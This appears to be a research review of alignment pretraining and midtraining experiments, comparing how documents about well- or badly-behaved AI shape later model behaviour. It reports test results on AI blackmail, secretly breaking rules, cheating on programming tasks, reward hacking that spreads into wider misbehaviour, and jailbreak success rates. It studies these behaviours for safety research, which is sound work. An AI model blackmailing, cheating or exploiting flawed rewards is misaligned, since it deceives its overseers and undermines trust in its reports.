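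All four models then received the same fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by training on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When the prompt told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good documents chose the bad action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model with ordinary text. The model with bad documents had done worse than the one with ordinary text before this training, but now it did better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target.

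Good documents also worked when models saw them only in an extra stage at the end of pretraining, with about a tenth as much synthetic text. After fine-tuning, these models chose the bad action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for models that had the documents throughout pretraining. The documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment. Pretraining data did affect how far it spread in the artificial grid, but the mixtures there differed by far more than 1 percent.

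Each condition had only one model. The error bars cover different prompt wordings, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. That matters little for a drop from 45 to 9 percent, but it makes the rise from 45 to 51 percent less certain. The training included no reinforcement learning, and the models chose between two listed actions, which is much simpler than carrying out a task.

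### The same documents in a reasoning model

OpenAI tested some of these documents in a model similar to o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model that newer systems have surpassed. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) describing well-behaved AI and another on the same number describing badly behaved AI. They gave a third copy neither set. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the documents' effect.

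On the questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the model trained with good documents did best and the one trained with bad documents did worst, as expected, but the differences were smaller than in the original experiment. They were even smaller on the textbook questions.

The results were less consistent on seven chat tests, which included a blackmail scenario and real ChatGPT conversations chosen because they tended to draw out deception. The models with good and bad documents scored similarly on five of the tests. The model with good documents behaved better than the one with bad documents in the blackmail scenario, but worse on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model without documents on every test.

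The differences between the three models disappeared on average in the agent tests, which measured, for example, whether a model secretly broke rules or cheated on programming tasks it could not solve honestly.

In the chat tests, the documents' subject seems to have mattered more than whether the AI in them behaved well. OpenAI suggests that documents showing good behaviour and those showing bad behaviour may both have made problems of AI behaviour more salient to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. Something similar happened to the model trained with bad documents in *Alignment Pretraining*. In both experiments, the immediate effect of bad examples poorly predicted their effect after further training.

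OpenAI also suggests that 340 million tokens may not have been enough. But Tice and colleagues saw a large effect from a late stage with only 500 million tokens of synthetic text, so the amount seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. Reinforcement learning is a more plausible explanation, because scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during it, and by more than the documents changed them. However, some tests resembled the documents more closely than others, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of later training from the effect of an unfamiliar test.

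OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and they covered only one kind of document. Stories in which an AI makes a good choice may be less effective than documents that explain a model's specification, such as those that reduced harmful actions in the email test.

### Comments from the start of pretraining

Minder and colleagues looked more closely at timing in Synthetic Persona Pretraining, their method of adding first-person comments on values to ordinary documents. They trained some models with the comments throughout pretraining and others with the comments only in the final stage. For the second group, that stage repeated the documents with the comments added, but only the comments counted towards the loss, so both groups learned from exactly the same tokens.

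One test used moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and can either report them or hide them so that patients keep getting the drug. The early comments made a 3-billion-parameter model choose risky actions less often, while the late ones did not improve on ordinary pretraining. Among 16 values, models with early comments also prioritised truthfulness and justice most. The other models favoured learning and creativity.

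This advantage was much larger in the bigger experiment:

| Measure | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of early over late comments in moral dilemmas | about 4 points | 19 points |
| Same advantage on hard questions about the listed values | about 7 points | 14 points |

Late comments protected models as well as early ones, or slightly better, against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a refusal. This fits the earlier finding that safety text preserved refusals better when it came last. Refusals may therefore depend more on recent training, while choices in dilemmas may depend more on early training.

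After further training on 60,000 chemistry examples, all the models followed the listed values less closely, although those with early comments still followed them more closely than the others. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate of jailbreaks rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent, depending on the model. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the chemistry training prevented most of the damage.

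The researchers also removed from fine-tuning every example that cited a particular article of their list of values. A model with early comments still cited the missing article 21 percent as often as usual, while a model with ordinary pretraining never did. This shows that information from pretraining can reach the finished assistant. But a model can cite an article without following it, just as the dispatchers could recite the Charter after they had stopped obeying it.

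These results seem to conflict with *Alignment Pretraining*, where late documents worked nearly as well as early ones. This may be because the documents in that study showed an AI making choices much like those in the test, whereas the comments never mentioned the dilemmas. A model might need longer exposure to extend a value to situations so different from its training text.

Minder and colleagues measured preferences by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the listed options. In OpenAI's experiment, the clearest effects also appeared on multiple-choice questions and did not extend to agent tests. So it is still unknown whether early comments would change what an agent does, or whether their effect would survive reinforcement learning.

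### Documents about compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh chose animal welfare because developers rarely train for it, which makes the effect of new documents easier to see. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, the documents presented compassion for animals as something that helpful and honest AI systems naturally develop. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,700 such documents and another on questions with compassionate answers. They then tested both copies on 26 questions about situations such as farming and wildlife management, and followed this with ordinary instruction training that had nothing to do with animals:

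| Later training examples | Score after documents | Score after questions and answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

The documents' advantage had disappeared after 5,000 examples. The experiment doesn't show that documents are a better format than questions and answers, because the model trained on documents saw 5.12 million relevant tokens and the model trained on questions and answers saw only 0.19 million. The test seems to measure general skill at answering questions as well as compassion, since 5,000 examples unrelated to animals raised the second model's score by 11 points.

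Some effects lasted longer. In another experiment, a model trained on the animal documents showed more compassion for people than one trained on documents about urban density, and this difference remained after later instruction training. The researchers also found that reinforcement learning from an AI's ratings barely reduced compassion for animals, while ordinary fine-tuning greatly reduced it. The OpenAI result might suggest the opposite, although the two kinds of reinforcement learning had little in common.

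Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results differ from those of *Alignment Pretraining* because they trained on documents after the model had learned to follow instructions. The amount of later training can't explain the difference, since Tice and colleagues fine-tuned on about 4 billion tokens and still saw an effect. But Tice and colleagues also used far more synthetic text, even in their late condition. An experiment that varied the amount of synthetic text and the order of training separately would show which matters.

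### Laboratory statements and later tests

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic are more optimistic. They report that Anthropic has used documents about its constitution, along with improved examples and more varied reinforcement learning, to train every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. In their experiments, however, the documents' benefits survived reinforcement learning on tasks meant to make a model harmless, whereas OpenAI used tasks in mathematics, programming and reasoning. Reinforcement learning is more likely to preserve the documents' effect when both have the same aim.

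Kutasov and colleagues say they "don't have systematic evidence about how these methods scale". They also don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards if its training encourages this. They found that a model can do better on a test without improving much in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

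Geodesic Research, the group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, objects that the Anthropic report lacks the detail needed to replicate it and doesn't test reinforcement learning that pushes a model towards bad behaviour. The group has been working on personas that survive such pressure, and one member, Kyle O'Brien, described the early results as modestly positive but not ready for production. Geodesic Research is also moving away from full pretraining runs, which is understandable given their cost but will make it harder to test whether early text has effects that late text cannot produce.

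*Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026) reports a less encouraging result on *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Learning to do this can make a model misbehave more widely. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that described reward hacking as a way to help developers find and fix such flaws, but this did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. Together with the negative result in *Alignment Pretraining*, this suggests that changing what a model has read about AI doesn't reliably control how it generalizes from bad training.

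Forecasting such failures is also difficult. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests whether an AI can read a fine-tuning dataset and predict how it will change a model. The benchmark has more than 5,000 questions about 17 models and 32 datasets. Frontier models did poorly when simply asked for a forecast. Removing examples that a forecast had flagged usually improved a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, the easiest test to run, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear. OpenAI's experiment also had its most favourable result on the easiest test.

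*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* concludes that there is too little public evidence to say whether midtraining solves the hardest problems of aligning powerful AI. It adds that its methods may not match those of the leading companies.

### Which toy findings have held so far

Researchers have tested the main toy findings at very different sizes. In the table, "held" means that the direction of the effect was the same:

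| Finding | Largest relevant test | Result | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common pattern can displace a learned rule | 1.4 billion parameters | Held in small Pythia models; no collapse from 410 million | Editing the evidence in larger models |
| Larger models can learn rarer rules | 4 billion | Held | Norms of conduct; frontier models |
| Exceptions weaken a rule gradually, with no jump at the Tolerance Principle's limit | BabyBERTa, a small model | Found only there | Larger models |
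| Models resist random errors better than a consistent false rule | 3.08 billion | Held in the main comparisons | Conflicting norms in ordinary text |
| Models extend a speaker's habits to new subjects | Four-layer transformer; related evidence from GPT-4o | GPT-4o has features that resemble personas | The same test in a large model |
| Early rule-following text makes a norm easier to restore | Four-layer transformer; related test at 3 billion | Early text helped with dilemmas but not jailbreaks | The original schedule in a large model |
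| Refusal spreads between tasks that share components | Four-layer transformer | Weaker link than with two layers | Language models trained on ordinary text |
| Bad behaviour spreads more by task than by subject | 14 billion | Held | Frontier models; long reinforcement learning |
| Documents influence which motive a model learns from ambiguous examples | 110 billion | Held, but a few conflicting examples could override it | Long reinforcement learning at this size |

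Often a finding hasn't been shown in larger models only because nobody has tested them for it. The BabyBERTa result in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, for example, gives little evidence about how many exceptions to a rule a frontier model can tolerate.

### The case for toy experiments

The main advantage of an artificial corpus is that it lets researchers isolate causes. OpenAI's two sets of documents both improved some chat scores, but it is hard to tell whether the subject, the style or simply the extra text was responsible. In a small artificial corpus, a researcher could change these one at a time.

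Controlled experiments can show that a factor has an effect, but not how important it is in ordinary training. A frontier model learns about honesty from explanations, examples, arguments and rewards all at once, so the frequency of examples could matter a great deal for a model trained on TinyStories and very little for a frontier model. Comparisons such as the one with the filtered model in *Alignment Pretraining* are a useful complement because they measure the effect of text that real models are trained on.

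Small experiments also take little enough compute to repeat with many seeds, which helps rule out chance results. But repetition can't show whether an effect depends on the network's size or the kind of text, since all the runs share both. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that the training of large models varies surprisingly little between seeds, which would make repetition less important for large models.

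The best evidence that findings carry over comes from patterns that reappear in larger models. One example is the order of collapse in the Pythia models. Another is the influence of task on misalignment, which Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found in both artificial text and English (*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, 2026). A third is Krestnikov's contrast between random errors and a consistent false rule.

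These successes mostly concern the direction of an effect or a ranking. They don't justify using a number from a toy experiment, such as a safe share of violations, to train a real model. Similar behaviour is also weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

### The case against

Findings from toy networks may not carry over to frontier models, because toy networks are trained on nothing about morality. A frontier model's training data includes so much about it that the model might learn a new norm from a single explanation or reject one that seems cruel.

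The lack of such knowledge is useful when researchers want to see what training on the rule alone can do. They can then add the missing knowledge. The animal experiment started with a model that had read ordinary text, and *Alignment Pretraining* removed one part of such text to measure its effect. A similar study could pretrain models with and without stories in which people explain why cruelty is wrong, then teach both the same unfamiliar rule against it. If the model that had read the stories needed fewer examples, the difference would show how much existing moral knowledge helps. Without such experiments, toy results remain a better guide to how models learn arbitrary conventions than to how they learn norms that people can justify.

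Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem. Most toy language experiments end after next-token training, but developers go on to train frontier models with rewards for tasks, sometimes for long sequences of actions. The OpenAI result suggests that this later training can outweigh differences produced by earlier training documents. The maze agents learned by reinforcement, but they had no language and encountered only two goals.

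Researchers could add this reinforcement learning stage to a toy experiment. They could take the profile models that saw rule-following text first and those that saw it last, and reward both for an unrelated skill, such as writing grammatical sentences. They could reward a second pair for sentences that happen to break the rules. If early text had a lasting effect in the first pair but not in the second, what was rewarded would matter more than the use of reinforcement learning itself. That could help explain why Anthropic and OpenAI got such different results. The experiment would still leave out much of what makes real tasks difficult, such as planning and using tools.

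Some effects also appear or vanish as models grow. The pronoun rule collapsed only in smaller Pythia models, so a study limited to those models would have overstated the danger. Studies using only small models would also have missed the preference for correct solutions on Krestnikov's main corpus and the influence of the Charter documents.

Emergent misalignment may be another such case. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found it consistently across seeds in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more susceptible. The misalignment usually appeared late in fine-tuning, after the model had nearly finished learning the intended task, so stopping earlier could often prevent it. Because the length of training can also affect the result, comparisons between model sizes have to account for it.

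Researchers can test several model sizes and follow the trend, which worked for the ranking of the Pythia models. This is much harder with only two sizes, as with the early comments on values. Their advantage grew from 4 to 19 points, but the larger model had also trained on five times as much text. A third model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, would help show whether size or the extra text was responsible. With an answer, researchers would know which to increase next, but not whether the trend continues to frontier scale.
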